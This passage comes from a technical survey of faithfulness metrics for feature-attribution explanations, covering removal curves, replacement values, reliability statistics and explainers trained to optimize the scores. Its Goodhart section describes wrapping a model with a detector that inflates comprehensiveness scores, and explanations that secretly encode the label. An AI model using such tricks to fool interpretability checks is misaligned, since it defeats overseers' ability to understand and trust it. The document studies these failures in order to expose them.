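| Smooth | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Scattered | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

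The scattered attribution looks better when the most relevant features are removed first and worse when the least relevant are removed first, but the difference between the two areas is the same for both attributions. Taking the difference cancels only the part of the artefact that the two areas share. If the scattering lowered the first area by 0.05 and the second by 0.15, the scattered attribution would have an SRG of 0.40 and wrongly rank higher.

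The cancellation is more plausible with a full sweep. Removing the top 30% of features divides the image along the same boundary as removing the bottom 70%, so the two orders produce gaps with the same outlines. If the sweep stops at 20%, one order cuts around the top fifth of the features and the other around the bottom fifth, and the outlines may be quite different.

Blücher and colleagues checked 40 replacement strategies and report that the SRG gives consistent rankings where the separate orders had contradicted each other, a strong result for anyone who has to choose a replacement value. Consistent rankings can still be wrong, though, and because the SRG is a single difference, it doesn't show whether an attribution ranks irrelevant features too high or relevant ones too low. Møller and colleagues found stable rankings without the SRG for three methods under three replacement values.

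With a full sweep and the same replacement values, the SRG equals the insertion area minus the deletion area. In the earlier five-feature example, the SRG is 0.04 for method A and 0.24 for method B. Each value is twice the method's score on Hama and colleagues' measure, which is always the case in an additive model.

### What a random order adds

Random orders have an average SRG of zero, however the model handles unnatural inputs, because each order is as likely as its reverse and the two areas are therefore equal on average. Lan and colleagues confirmed this for Llama 3.1-8B with two random orders of the tokens, which gave an SRG of −0.006, with a margin of 0.01. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, reached 0.323. Attention Rollout and AtMan also scored above chance, but their intervals overlap, with margins of 0.02, so Rollout's small lead may be accidental.

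Scores based on a single removal order need a separate random baseline. Suppose that removing the 10% of pixels ranked highest by an attribution lowers the accuracy of the CIFAR-100 ResNet from 73% to 40%. If removing a random 10% lowers it to 42%, the attribution's ranking adds only 2 points to the drop.

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, build the baseline into a skill score, an idea from weather forecasting. They explained networks that assign temperature maps to decades, and computed the area under the ROAD curve up to 50% removal. For such a score, where lower is better, the formula is

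skill = 1 − (area of the method) / (area of a random attribution)

A skill of 0 means the attribution is no better than chance, and a skill of 1 would require an area of zero. Even a perfect attribution usually can't reach 1, because some predictions persist after the first few removals. Skill scores therefore aren't comparable across models. For example, the perfect attributions for Edin and colleagues' two linear models would have skills of 0.33 and 0.73.

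A random order scatters the removed pixels, which makes it hard for smooth heatmaps to beat under plain removal and easy to beat under ROAD. Tomsett and colleagues therefore added an edge detector as a second baseline. Its output looks much like a real heatmap but doesn't depend on the network. An attribution that beats random pixels but not the edge detector may get its score from the outlines in the image.

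If a random attribution beats a real one, either the real attribution or the test is flawed. Barr and colleagues found such a case when they used PGI, a score that perturbs the top features with noise, to test IG attributions for a spam classifier with several reference inputs. With Gaussian noise, a random attribution ranked above IG with a median reference. The order changed under marginal perturbation, and they concluded that Gaussian noise was probably the worse choice.

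Barr and colleagues also tested the scores on a logistic regression with synthetic data, where the correct explanations were known. As they shuffled a growing fraction of the explanations among the inputs, the area under the removal curve got steadily worse, as it should, but PGI did not. This gives some support for using areas rather than single cut-offs, at least for this kind of model and data.

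### Do the areas agree from image to image?

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their reliability tests from psychology, where researchers check whether different raters give similar marks. They treated each image as a rater and the attribution methods as the things being rated. They used 32 × 32 photos from CIFAR-10 and a network with 86% accuracy, and compared four attribution methods and the edge detector. They computed AOPC in both orders of removal, replacing pixels with either the dataset's mean or a random colour.

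One test asks whether the images agree on how to rank the methods. It uses Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. With two methods and many images, alpha is only about 0.16 if one method wins on 70% of the images, and 0.64 if it wins on 90%. A method can therefore have a clearly better average area even when it is hard to predict which method will win on the next image.

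The other two tests use rank correlations. One checks whether the scores of different methods rise and fall together across images, and the other checks whether different scores rank the same heatmaps similarly. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the scores can be statistically unreliable, that details such as the replacement value can have a significant effect, and that the scores they examined do not measure the same property. These findings are more worrying than a small change in an average for anyone judging the explanation of a single decision.

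Vandersmissen and Oramas obtained more reassuring figures for replacement values. For deletion, the rank correlation was 0.97 between scores using the mean and scores using random noise, and 0.89 between scores from removing single pixels and scores from removing 9 × 9 regions. For insertion, scores using the mean and scores using a blur had a correlation of 0.82. They infer that such settings change the scores but have little effect on which explanations rank higher.

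However, these correlations appear to compare images, not methods. If a network is very confident about one image and unsure about another, the first tends to have the larger area under any settings. The same effect could explain why explanations with good insertion scores tend to have bad deletion scores, which Vandersmissen and Oramas consider a contradiction. High confidence raises both areas, which is good for insertion and bad for deletion.

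In their results, deletion and ROAD scores agree across images but not in how they rank attribution methods. Across images, the correlation between the two scores is between 0.70 and 0.93, depending on the method. When the eight methods are ranked by average score, the correlation is −0.33 between deletion and ROAD, and 0.90 between insertion and ROAD.

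## Can a method score well without explaining well?

A good faithfulness area is strong evidence of a good explanation only if it is hard to get without one, which isn't always the case. An attribution can rank the features correctly but give them misleading scores. Researchers can train a method to optimize the area itself. A developer can also raise the score without changing any explanation, by changing how the model responds to altered inputs.

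### The right order with the wrong scores

Removal tests ignore the sizes of the scores. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) rescaled the scores in a heatmap of a bird photo in several ways that kept their order. The four resulting maps differ greatly in how tightly they focus on one spot, but they have the same deletion and insertion areas.

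Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting three further numbers. One is a sparsity score, which divides a map's highest score by its mean after min-max scaling. The mass-around-zero area of the scaled map equals 1 minus the inverse of this ratio, so the two measures are equivalent. For example, a ratio of 5 corresponds to an area of 0.80.

They also introduce a deletion correlation and an insertion correlation. The deletion correlation is the linear correlation between each removed region's attribution score and the drop in the output at that step. For six kinds of heatmap on a ResNet50, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.57. RISE had the highest deletion correlation but only the fourth-best deletion area. The insertion correlation was slightly negative for all six, so the size of a region's score had almost no linear relation to the effect of restoring it.

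Gomez and colleagues call a map well calibrated if the ratio of any two scores matches the ratio of their effects. A linear correlation can miss calibration errors, though, because adding a constant to every score changes these ratios but not the correlation. In the toy malware detector, the overconfident list 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 has a deletion correlation of 0.97, even though it gives the irrelevant INTERNET permission a score of 0.7.

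In 2024 Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, proposed a score that does react to such an offset, called Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS). For insertion, let R(k) be the model's output with the top k features restored, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Let S(k) be those features' share of the total absolute attribution. Then, apart from a final clipping and rescaling,

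MAS = average of R(k) − average of |R(k) − S(k)|

The second term penalizes any mismatch between the two curves. The earlier model has contributions of 0.40, 0.25, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05. If the attribution equals the contributions, both curves run 0, 0.40, 0.65, 0.90, 0.95, 1, so there is no penalty and the score is 0.65. Adding 0.2 to every attribution score flattens the second curve to 0, 0.30, 0.525, 0.75, 0.875, 1, and the overall score drops to 0.575.

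The penalty can reverse a ranking. For a photo of a warplane, a noisy variant of Integrated Gradients (IG) had a slightly better insertion area than guided backpropagation, 0.992 against 0.975. After subtracting penalties of 0.183 for the IG variant and 0.067 for guided backpropagation, guided backpropagation led by 0.908 to 0.809.

Walker and colleagues also found that method rankings are more consistent from image to image under MAS. With three methods on a ResNet-101, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.68 for deletion and from 0.48 to 0.63 for insertion. But they picked methods whose maps look very different and contain different amounts of noise. MAS penalizes noise by design, so some of the added consistency may reflect which maps are cleaner.

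MAS also assumes that scores should match the effects in one particular order of insertion, which is questionable when features overlap. The earlier example model outputs 1 if a text contains either of two suspicious words, P or Q, so restoring P alone brings the output to 1. An attribution that gives P all the credit therefore has no insertion penalty, while one that splits the credit equally has a penalty at k = 1. The equal split is the fairer description because the words are interchangeable.

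### Searching for the best area

If a score really measures the quality of an explanation, why not search for the explanation with the best score? Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, put this question to the field and tried it on a sentiment classifier. They used beam search, the algorithm that Edin and colleagues later used to find the limits of AOPC, to maximize comprehensiveness minus sufficiency:

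| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search scored best, as expected. An earlier paper, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), had also searched for explanations with good sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but it looked for a separate set of features at each cut-off instead of one ranking for all cut-offs.

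The average sentence in Zhou and Shah's test has 19 words, while a standard photo of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, far too many to rank by beam search. Two papers from 2026 therefore train a neural network to produce rankings with good area-under-curve scores.

### Ra-NEM: training on random cut-offs

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, by Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, appeared in October 2026. Its method, Ra-NEM, attaches a second network to the classifier, which itself stays unchanged. During training,

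1. the second network reads the classifier's internal activations for an image and gives every pixel a score,
2. the training program draws six values of k at random,
3. for each k, it keeps the top k pixels and replaces the rest with black, a blur or noise, and
4. it adjusts the second network to raise the classifier's probability for its original class.

Since an insertion area is an average over all cut-offs, raising the output at random ones raises the area.

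The third step causes a problem for training, which relies on the gradient, a measure of how a small change in each score would affect the output. With a strict top-k cut, a small change nearly always leaves the same pixels selected, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing. Ra-NEM adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the scores before picking the k largest. This is equivalent to drawing k pixels one at a time without replacement, with each pixel's chance proportional to the exponential of its score. The classifier still gets an all-or-nothing mask, but the gradient comes from a smooth S-shaped curve centred on the k-th score, as if pixels near the cut were partly included.

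Møller and colleagues also prove how far an area from n random cut-offs can stray from the full area over d features. If the outputs span the range from 0 to 1, the bound is

probability of an error above t ≤ 2 × exp[−2nt² / (1 − (n − 1)/d)]

For 50,176 pixels, about 184 random cut-offs keep the error within 0.1 with a probability of at least 95%. Keeping it within 0.01 takes about 13,500. These are worst-case figures, and most curves need fewer. Six cut-offs give almost no guarantee for a single image, but the errors average out over 10,000 training images. Using more cut-offs per image still improved the final score on a ResNet50, from 0.520 with one to 0.607 with six and 0.617 with eight.

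### When the best area gives the best subset

In a ranking with the best possible area, the top k features are not always the best subset of size k. Møller and colleagues show that they are, for every k, if the best subsets are nested, meaning that the best set of two features contains the best single feature, the best set of three contains the best two, and so on.

Suppose a model has three features. X alone gives an output of 0.5, and Y or Z alone gives 0.2. X with either of the others gives 0.6, but Y and Z together give 1.0, as do all three. The best single feature is X and the best pair is Y and Z, so no ranking can start with both. Starting with X gives outputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, which average 0.70. The order Y, Z, X gives 0.2, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.73. This order has the best area but puts X last, so a person who reads only the top feature misses the best single feature.

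The condition holds for additive models, but Møller and colleagues concede that it is "arguably unrealistic" for many real ones. They reply that any single heatmap makes the same assumption, because without it researchers would have to publish a different map for each k. That is fair, but it means even a perfectly optimized area is a compromise between cut-offs.

### Results on four image models

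Møller and colleagues tested Ra-NEM on 1,000 photos. Their score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, with a blur as the replacement for insertion and black for deletion:

| Model | Ra-NEM | Best other method | Ra-NEM's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) | 1st |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) | 1st |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.456 (IG) | 1st |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) | 5th |

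NEMt is an earlier method of the same family that selects pixels without ranking them. Ra-NEM has the best average, 0.494, and explains an image thousands of times faster than RISE. Ra-NEM's leads over RISE on ResNet50 and over IG on the transformer are less certain, and the paper excludes them from the differences it calls highly significant. When the researchers trained Ra-NEM five more times for ResNet50, the scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.602, all above RISE's score but below the 0.607 in the table.

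Ra-NEM came fifth on VGG16, behind four methods that were not built to maximize this score, so its training missed better rankings. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes focuses on the wrong area because it predicts a ranking in one pass, without testing alterations on the image itself. They also think that the smooth heatmaps of the other methods may suit this kind of network.

They checked the effect of the replacement value on ConvNeXt. The last column comes from the main experiment:

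| Method | Noise | Black | Blur | Blur for insertion, black for deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.468 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| IG | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.332 |

Ra-NEM leads throughout, although its lead is much smaller with a blur. RISE and IG change places in the fourth column, so the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods appears stable is true only of the first three.

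A version of Ra-NEM trained only with noise scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, almost the same as the full version, which trains with all three replacements. This suggests that Ra-NEM does not score well merely because it trains with the replacements used in the test.

### AHA: training on ranked regions

In April 2026, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, had presented a similar method called AHA. The two papers don't test each other's methods, and their scores come from different images and settings. The designs differ as follows:

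| | Ra-NEM | AHA |
|---|---|---|
| Training goal | High output with the top k pixels kept | High insertion area and low deletion area |
| Input of the explaining network | The classifier's activations | The image and the class to explain |
| Units ranked in training | Single pixels | Regions of a grid |
| Cut-offs per image | 6, random | 16, evenly spaced |

AHA makes the whole ranking differentiable, not just the top-k cut. It builds a table of how well each region's score fits each rank, adds Gumbel noise, and rescales the rows and columns until each one sums to 1. Each region is then spread across several ranks, and adding up its shares of the first k ranks gives a soft mask.

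Schinagl and colleagues argue that if AHA ranked single pixels, it could learn scattered patterns that exploit weaknesses of the classifier, which is the kind of cheating the previous section described. They therefore rank regions, vary the size and position of the grid, and penalize isolated peaks.

On a vision transformer, AHA's insertion area minus its deletion area was 0.473, compared with 0.496 for the best rival, TIS. Three steps of further training on the test image raised AHA's score to 0.527. Those steps optimize the same areas that the test then measures on that image.

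Another of their experiments tests whether a high area requires knowledge of the model being explained. They trained AHA on one vision transformer and used its heatmaps to explain another. The score was 0.650, below the 0.715 of an AHA trained on the right model but above the 0.624 of MDA, which searches for the best order for each image using the right model. Schinagl and colleagues see this as a sign that an explainer transfers well between related models, which tend to rely on similar evidence. They may be right, but the result also means that a high area can't show that an explanation captures what is specific to one network.

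### Better scores for the same explanations

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, applied it to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They noticed that a text with its top words removed, or only its top words left, is easy to tell from an ordinary text. So they trained a detector to recognize these cases and wrapped it around a classifier:

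- For an ordinary text, the wrapped model gives the classifier's usual output.
- If only the top words are left, it reports full confidence in the original label.
- If the top words are missing, it reports zero confidence in that label.

The predictions and explanations for ordinary texts stay the same. With the top 10% of words as the explanation, comprehensiveness on movie reviews changed as follows:

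| Explanation | Original model | Wrapped model |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words score far better on the wrapped model than LIME did on the original. Hsia and colleagues used a single cut-off, but a detector trained on several could presumably inflate an average over cut-offs too.

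A defender of the scores could reply that they are correct about the wrapped model, whose output does collapse when those words are removed. The trick also changes the model, so it can't help one attribution method beat another on an untampered model. But it is a serious problem for comparisons between models, especially when a developer advertises a model as easy to explain. It also shows that these scores depend on how a model behaves on inputs that users never submit, such as reviews with a tenth of the words missing.

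### Explanations that carry a code

An explanation can also reveal the label through its choice of features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) analysed systems in which one network, the selector, picks features and a second network predicts the label from them, with both trained together. The selector can learn to signal the label by its choice, and a single feature is enough if there are at least as many features as classes. Hsia and colleagues give the example of a selector that picks a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one.

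Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define an explanation as encoding if the choice of features provides information about the label beyond what the values of those features provide. In their example, an explanation shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it isn't. Neither feature has anything to do with pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can infer the diagnosis from which one is shown.

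The plain deletion area detects this crude form. It uses the original model, which wasn't trained on the code, and removing the height from the input doesn't change the output. Tests that train a new model on the altered inputs, such as ROAR, are more vulnerable to it.

A deletion score can also fail to show whether an explanation includes a feature that controls which other feature the model uses. Suppose a model outputs feature a when c is 1, and feature b when c is 0. For an input with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, an explanation that shows only a omits c, which is why a mattered. With zero as the replacement value, the deletion curve is 1, 0, 0, 0 for both the ranking a, b, c and the ranking a, c, b, so the deletion area is the same wherever c comes after a. The insertion curves differ, with 0, 0, 0, 1 for the first ranking and 0, 0, 1, 1 for the second.

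Puli and colleagues built an image version in which a colour patch determines which of two animal pictures sets the label. They compared ROAR with EVAL-X, a score from *Have We Learned to Explain?* that uses a separate model trained on randomly masked inputs, and with their own STRIPE-X. Higher is better in each column:

| Explanation shows | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the decisive picture | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
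| Always the same picture | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The decisive picture without the colour | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR scores the explanation that hides the colour as highly as the complete one. EVAL-X scores the complete one highest, but still scores the one that hides the colour above an explanation that always shows the same picture and so encodes nothing. STRIPE-X takes the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty for the information that the selection itself carries about the label. With a large enough penalty, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one, if the evaluator can estimate this information accurately.

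Hsia and colleagues had already found a different way to score well on EVAL-X. As the explanation for each movie review, they used the words most typical of the predicted label in the training data, without looking at how the model had reached its prediction. The EVAL-X model was right 83.7% of the time with ten such words and 92.4% with 100, almost the same as the classifier's own accuracy of 92.5%.

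Such explanations also occur without any intent to cheat. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "That is it" or by an instruction to swap the two adjectives. They told it to list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective applied.

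### Is the area a definition or a proxy?

Møller and colleagues argue that if faithfulness as these curves define it is desirable, then optimizing the area is "a principled way of generating high-quality attributions". On that view, the only open question is whether the gains carry over to new images and replacement values, and for Ra-NEM they largely do. Schinagl and colleagues optimize the same areas but call them "proxy measures of explanation quality". If the area is a proxy, training on it makes a high score much weaker evidence of a good explanation. The score then shows that the training worked, and a comparison with LIME or IG is unfair because those methods have other goals.

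Zhou and Shah offer an argument that makes the first view hard to hold on its own. For any method at all, someone can define a score on which it comes first, for instance the closeness of an explanation to that method's own output. Winning on a score therefore means little unless there is a separate reason to trust the score. Hsia and colleagues suggest what such a reason would look like: serious efforts to raise the score should bring real improvements, as efforts to lower error rates on the ImageNet photo collection did for computer vision. By that standard, the results of tests that played no part in the training matter most, and the published tests vary in how independent they are:

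| Test | Result | Independence from the area |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels replaced before the label changes | Ra-NEM needs 17% on ResNet50, RISE 24% | Low: another reading of a deletion curve |
| MAS, insertion minus deletion | AHA 0.471, MDA 0.497, TIS 0.230 | Low: includes the areas |
| ROAD, difference of the two removal orders | AHA 0.555, TIS 0.543, MDA 0.498 | Moderate: also a removal test, but fills gaps differently |
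| Overlap with hand-drawn object outlines (average precision) | AHA 0.790, MDA 0.796, TIS 0.705 | High, but measures plausibility |
| Similarity of heatmaps after randomizing the model's weights | Ra-NEM 0.05 | High, but random heatmaps would also pass |

Zhou and Shah's own checks support optimization. On their sentiment classifier, the beam-search explanations did well on average under several other scores, were competitive in tests with known answers, and showed no strong sign of exploiting quirks of the model.

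Schinagl and colleagues also tested a case where the right answer was known. They retrained a classifier on photos in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, until it recognized all such photos. The AHA network, trained on the original classifier, at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle. After a few steps of optimizing the areas on the new classifier, the heatmap shifted to the circle. This is the best evidence that optimizing the area can lead to a correct explanation, though it consists of a few example images.

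Models whose rules are fully known would allow a stricter test. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 networks by hand so that each detects one chemical pattern in a molecule. An explanation is right if it ranks the atoms of the pattern above all others. They built two versions of each network, with different final steps that give the same classifications. IG ranked the atoms perfectly on every positive example for 11 of the 14 networks with one final step, but for only one of the 14 with the other. Ra-NEM and AHA explain images, so testing them this way would require a visual equivalent, such as the synthetic images with known relevant pixels in *AttributionLab*.

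## How should cut-offs be chosen and reported?

Since the choice of cut-offs can decide which method wins, evaluators need a reason for it. Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to look for one. They break a faithfulness score into three parts:

- the comparisons, meaning the altered inputs that the evaluator runs through the model and how much each one counts
- the assessment, which defines what response from the model speaks for the explanation
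- the aggregation, which turns the assessments into one number, usually by averaging

On this account, AOPC and comprehensiveness at a single k use the same assessment (the drop in the output) and the same aggregation (a mean). They differ only in their comparisons, since comprehensiveness uses one altered input and AOPC uses a sweep of them with equal weights. An evaluator who sets the range and grid therefore decides what "faithful" means in the study.

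Even with k fixed, the three parts leave plenty of room for disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four yes-or-no features and compare three attributions of the same output, with k = 2. Besides sufficiency and comprehensiveness they use infidelity, the mean squared gap between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the actual change, here with one feature removed at a time:

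| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on one of the three scores. Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the scores is correct in general, because a list of numbers alone doesn't determine how to read it as a claim about the model. Someone who wants to predict the effect of changing a single feature should use the attribution in the top row, while someone looking for two features whose joint removal hurts the most should use the one in the bottom row. The evaluator has to justify the choice of score by the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

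### Reasons for refusing a loan

US lenders who refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for identifying these reasons. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and uses Shapley values to assign each factor a share of the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. The notice to the applicant lists the k factors with the largest shares.

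Here k is the number of reasons given in the notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number but calls more than four "not likely to be helpful". A separate law limits the key factors reported for a credit score to four, or five if the number of inquiries about the applicant is one of them. An evaluator therefore has good reason to end the range of k at about four. Each factor may combine several columns of data, so a test that removes single columns would not match the notice.

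The guidance still doesn't determine k for a given applicant. The CFPB also forbids lenders to leave out any factor that was a principal reason, and some refusals will have one such factor while others have five. An evaluator could set k for each notice to the number of reasons the lender actually lists.

The length matters in an example from Shanklin and colleagues. An applicant has a short credit history and uses much of the available credit. Together these raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so they rank late payments first and inquiries second. Ranking the factors by the effect of replacing each one alone would put history and credit use at the top, with 4 each. Replacing the factors in these two orders lowers the log-odds as follows:

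| Reasons in the notice | Shapley ranking | Single-replacement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 7 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The single-replacement ranking is better for a notice with one reason, and the Shapley ranking is better for two or three. With four reasons, both rankings give the same factors. Over all four lengths, the Shapley ranking averages 6.9 and the single-replacement ranking 6.1, but each applicant gets a notice of only one length. The best pair is late payments plus either of the two interacting factors, with a drop of 7, but neither ranking has such a pair as its top two.

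Shanklin and colleagues also conclude that the replacement values should come from a reference profile close to the approval threshold. Applicants want to know why they fell short of approval, and one method that the CFPB accepts compares them with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, though its published illustration uses a more favourable one, at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

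The setting supports an upper limit for k and a reference profile, but the treatment of interactions still needs an argument. Shapley values avoid counting a joint effect twice, but ranking by them here gives a two-reason notice that lists only late payments and inquiries. If the applicant's credit-use figure is a clerical error, an applicant reading that notice would have no reason to check it, although correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4. Ranking by single replacements has the opposite weakness because, as in the earlier OR model, it gives no credit to two factors when either one alone can trigger a penalty.

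A general-purpose attribution method has no single use that would set the cut-off, k. An analyst may read the top ten features, and a developer may use the same ranking to discard half the inputs. *AGOP-IxG*, a paper named after its method, recommends matching the method to the user for this reason. On three synthetic tasks with known contributions, AGOP-IxG had the best rank correlation for single predictions. On one of two real datasets, it came last of five at ranking features for the dataset as a whole. An evaluator without a particular user in mind can't justify a single k, but can show how much the result depends on it.

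### A single k

Testing only at k, the number of features a reader will look at, keeps irrelevant cut-offs out of the result. It also takes little compute, with one altered input per explanation if the replacement values are fixed. But neither the order within the top k nor the ranking below it affects the result. Repeating the test at a few neighbouring values of k shows whether the best-scoring method depends on the exact number.

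The top k features must also be chosen separately for each method, using that method's own scores. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares four ways of scoring features inside a neural network. One test selects the k features with the largest SHAP scores and correlates every method's scores with the effects of removing those features. The SHAP scores vary little within that group, which lowers SHAP's correlation, while the other methods' scores keep their spread. The paper therefore flags these results and offers a test on all 116 features as an alternative.

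The larger set also gives a more precise estimate. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around a true correlation of zero is about ±0.44 with 20 features and ±0.18 with 116. The 20-feature interval is narrower than the paper suggests when it describes it as covering most of the range from −1 to 1, but a correlation near zero in a sample of 20 still can't rule out a moderate effect.

### An area over a limited range

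Measuring the area from the first feature to the highest plausible k rewards correct ordering and keeps the altered inputs fairly close to real ones. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, mask at most 15% of the pixels for the second reason. Researchers should justify their choice of end point, because nothing after it affects the score.

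The weights also need a justification. An average over k = 1 to 4 gives the top feature the most weight, which suits readers who often stop early. If everyone reads all four reasons in a notice, the score at k = 4 fits better. An evaluator who knew how many features people look at could weight the score at each k by the share of readers who stop there.

A limited range works for sparsity too. Suppose an analyst would never ignore a feature with more than a fifth of the top score. The band around zero then only needs to grow to R = 0.2. Dividing the area by R keeps it between 0 and 1, and it again has a closed form:

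partial area = average over all features of max(0, 1 − a/R)

where a is a feature's absolute score divided by the largest one. Take the two earlier lists of ten scores, one with a single 1 and nine scores of 0.1, the other with two 1s and eight zeros. Their full areas are nearly equal, at 0.81 and 0.80. Up to R = 0.2 they are 0.45 and 0.80, which reflects the analyst's view that only the zeros are safe to ignore.

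### The whole curve

A plotted curve lets readers look up the cut-off they care about and see where two methods cross. Balfaqih and Arief do this in their freight study. They replace the top 0 to 10 features with training averages and plot how far the predicted probability of air transport moves. Shaded bands show the range across six models. At k = 5, the values in percentage points are:

| Order of removal | Average change | Range across models |
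|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 18.3 | 14.0 to 24.4 |
| LIME | 16.3 | 9.2 to 23.7 |
| Random | 4.7 | 3.5 to 7.2 |

Both methods beat a random order, since even the least affected model under SHAP or LIME changes more than the most affected one under random removal. Balfaqih and Arief also check the effect of the replacement value. For the 43 of 47 features that are yes-or-no, the average is a value that no shipment has. When they instead draw replacement values at random from the training data, the changes are 19.3 points for SHAP, 17.9 for LIME and 5.9 for a random order.

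The bands are much less useful for comparing SHAP with LIME. They overlap heavily, but each one mixes models that react strongly with models that react weakly, so they would still overlap even if SHAP led by two points on every model. A curve of the difference between the two methods, with its own band, would show whether SHAP leads.

Curves take up space, and it is hard to rank 20 methods by comparing them visually. Reporting a few separate numbers can preserve some of the curves' detail. *MCIR* (2026) measures the disagreement between a fast version of an attribution and the full one separately for the complete ranking, the top K features, and the deletion and insertion curves. Readers can then see whether the two versions agree on the top features, even if they differ on unimportant ones.

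### Several ranges

An evaluator who has saved the curves can compute areas over any number of ranges without running the model again. Reporting the areas up to, say, 5%, 20% and 100% of the features, and pointing out any change in the ranking of methods, shows readers whether the winner depends on the range. This works best if the evaluator fixes the ranges before seeing the results. The drawback is that there may be no overall winner, for example if one method is better up to 10% and another is better beyond that. Near such a crossing the differences between methods are small, and some reversals will be due to chance.

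Varying the range doesn't test the other settings. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that deletion and insertion rankings are highly sensitive to the replacement value. Testing three ranges with three replacement values gives nine comparisons, and only a new replacement value requires running the model again.

### The smallest removal that changes the prediction

Some scores need no range because the test ends when the model's decision changes. Gevaert and colleagues include one called Minimal Subset, which counts how many top features the evaluator has to remove before the predicted class changes. For a refused loan, this would be the number of factors that must change before the lender approves, which an applicant may well want to know.

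This score can take many more model runs than an area. Gevaert and colleagues say it can need up to one run per feature, whereas an area needs only one run per step. Binary search over the ranking isn't a safe shortcut, because the prediction may change and then change back. Like AUC-TP, the score ignores any fall in probability that leaves the label unchanged. In a two-class model, an input that starts at a probability of 0.52 may change class after almost any removal.

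Forecasts have no class to change, so the evaluator still has to choose an arbitrary threshold, but for the size of the change instead of the number of features. Ozyegen and colleagues tried several thresholds and settled on a 10% change in the forecast. If a forecast never changes that much, they record a score of 100%. Random orders on one of their networks averaged 99%, so the score there mostly shows that the forecast hardly responded.

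The replacement value also matters here. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, changing the prediction of the image model ConvNeXt requires replacing 21% of the pixels when they are ranked by Ra-NEM, 44% when ranked by RISE and 53% when ranked by Integrated Gradients (IG). RISE beats IG on this measure, as it does on area when black is used for both insertion and deletion. IG has the better area only when the test uses blur for insertion and black for deletion.

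### When is a lead too small to report?

The two real datasets in *AGOP-IxG* show how little a ranking by area can mean. The curves show the accuracy of models retrained without the top 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50% of features. Lower areas are better, and the figures are means and standard deviations over four runs:

| Method | Adult (income) | Credit (card default) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.3940 ± 0.0011 | 0.3813 ± 0.0039 |
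| Gradient times input | 0.3942 ± 0.0009 | 0.3834 ± 0.0014 |
| LIME | 0.3951 ± 0.0020 | 0.3743 ± 0.0030 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 ± 0.0023 | 0.3755 ± 0.0025 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 ± 0.0016 | 0.3787 ± 0.0012 |

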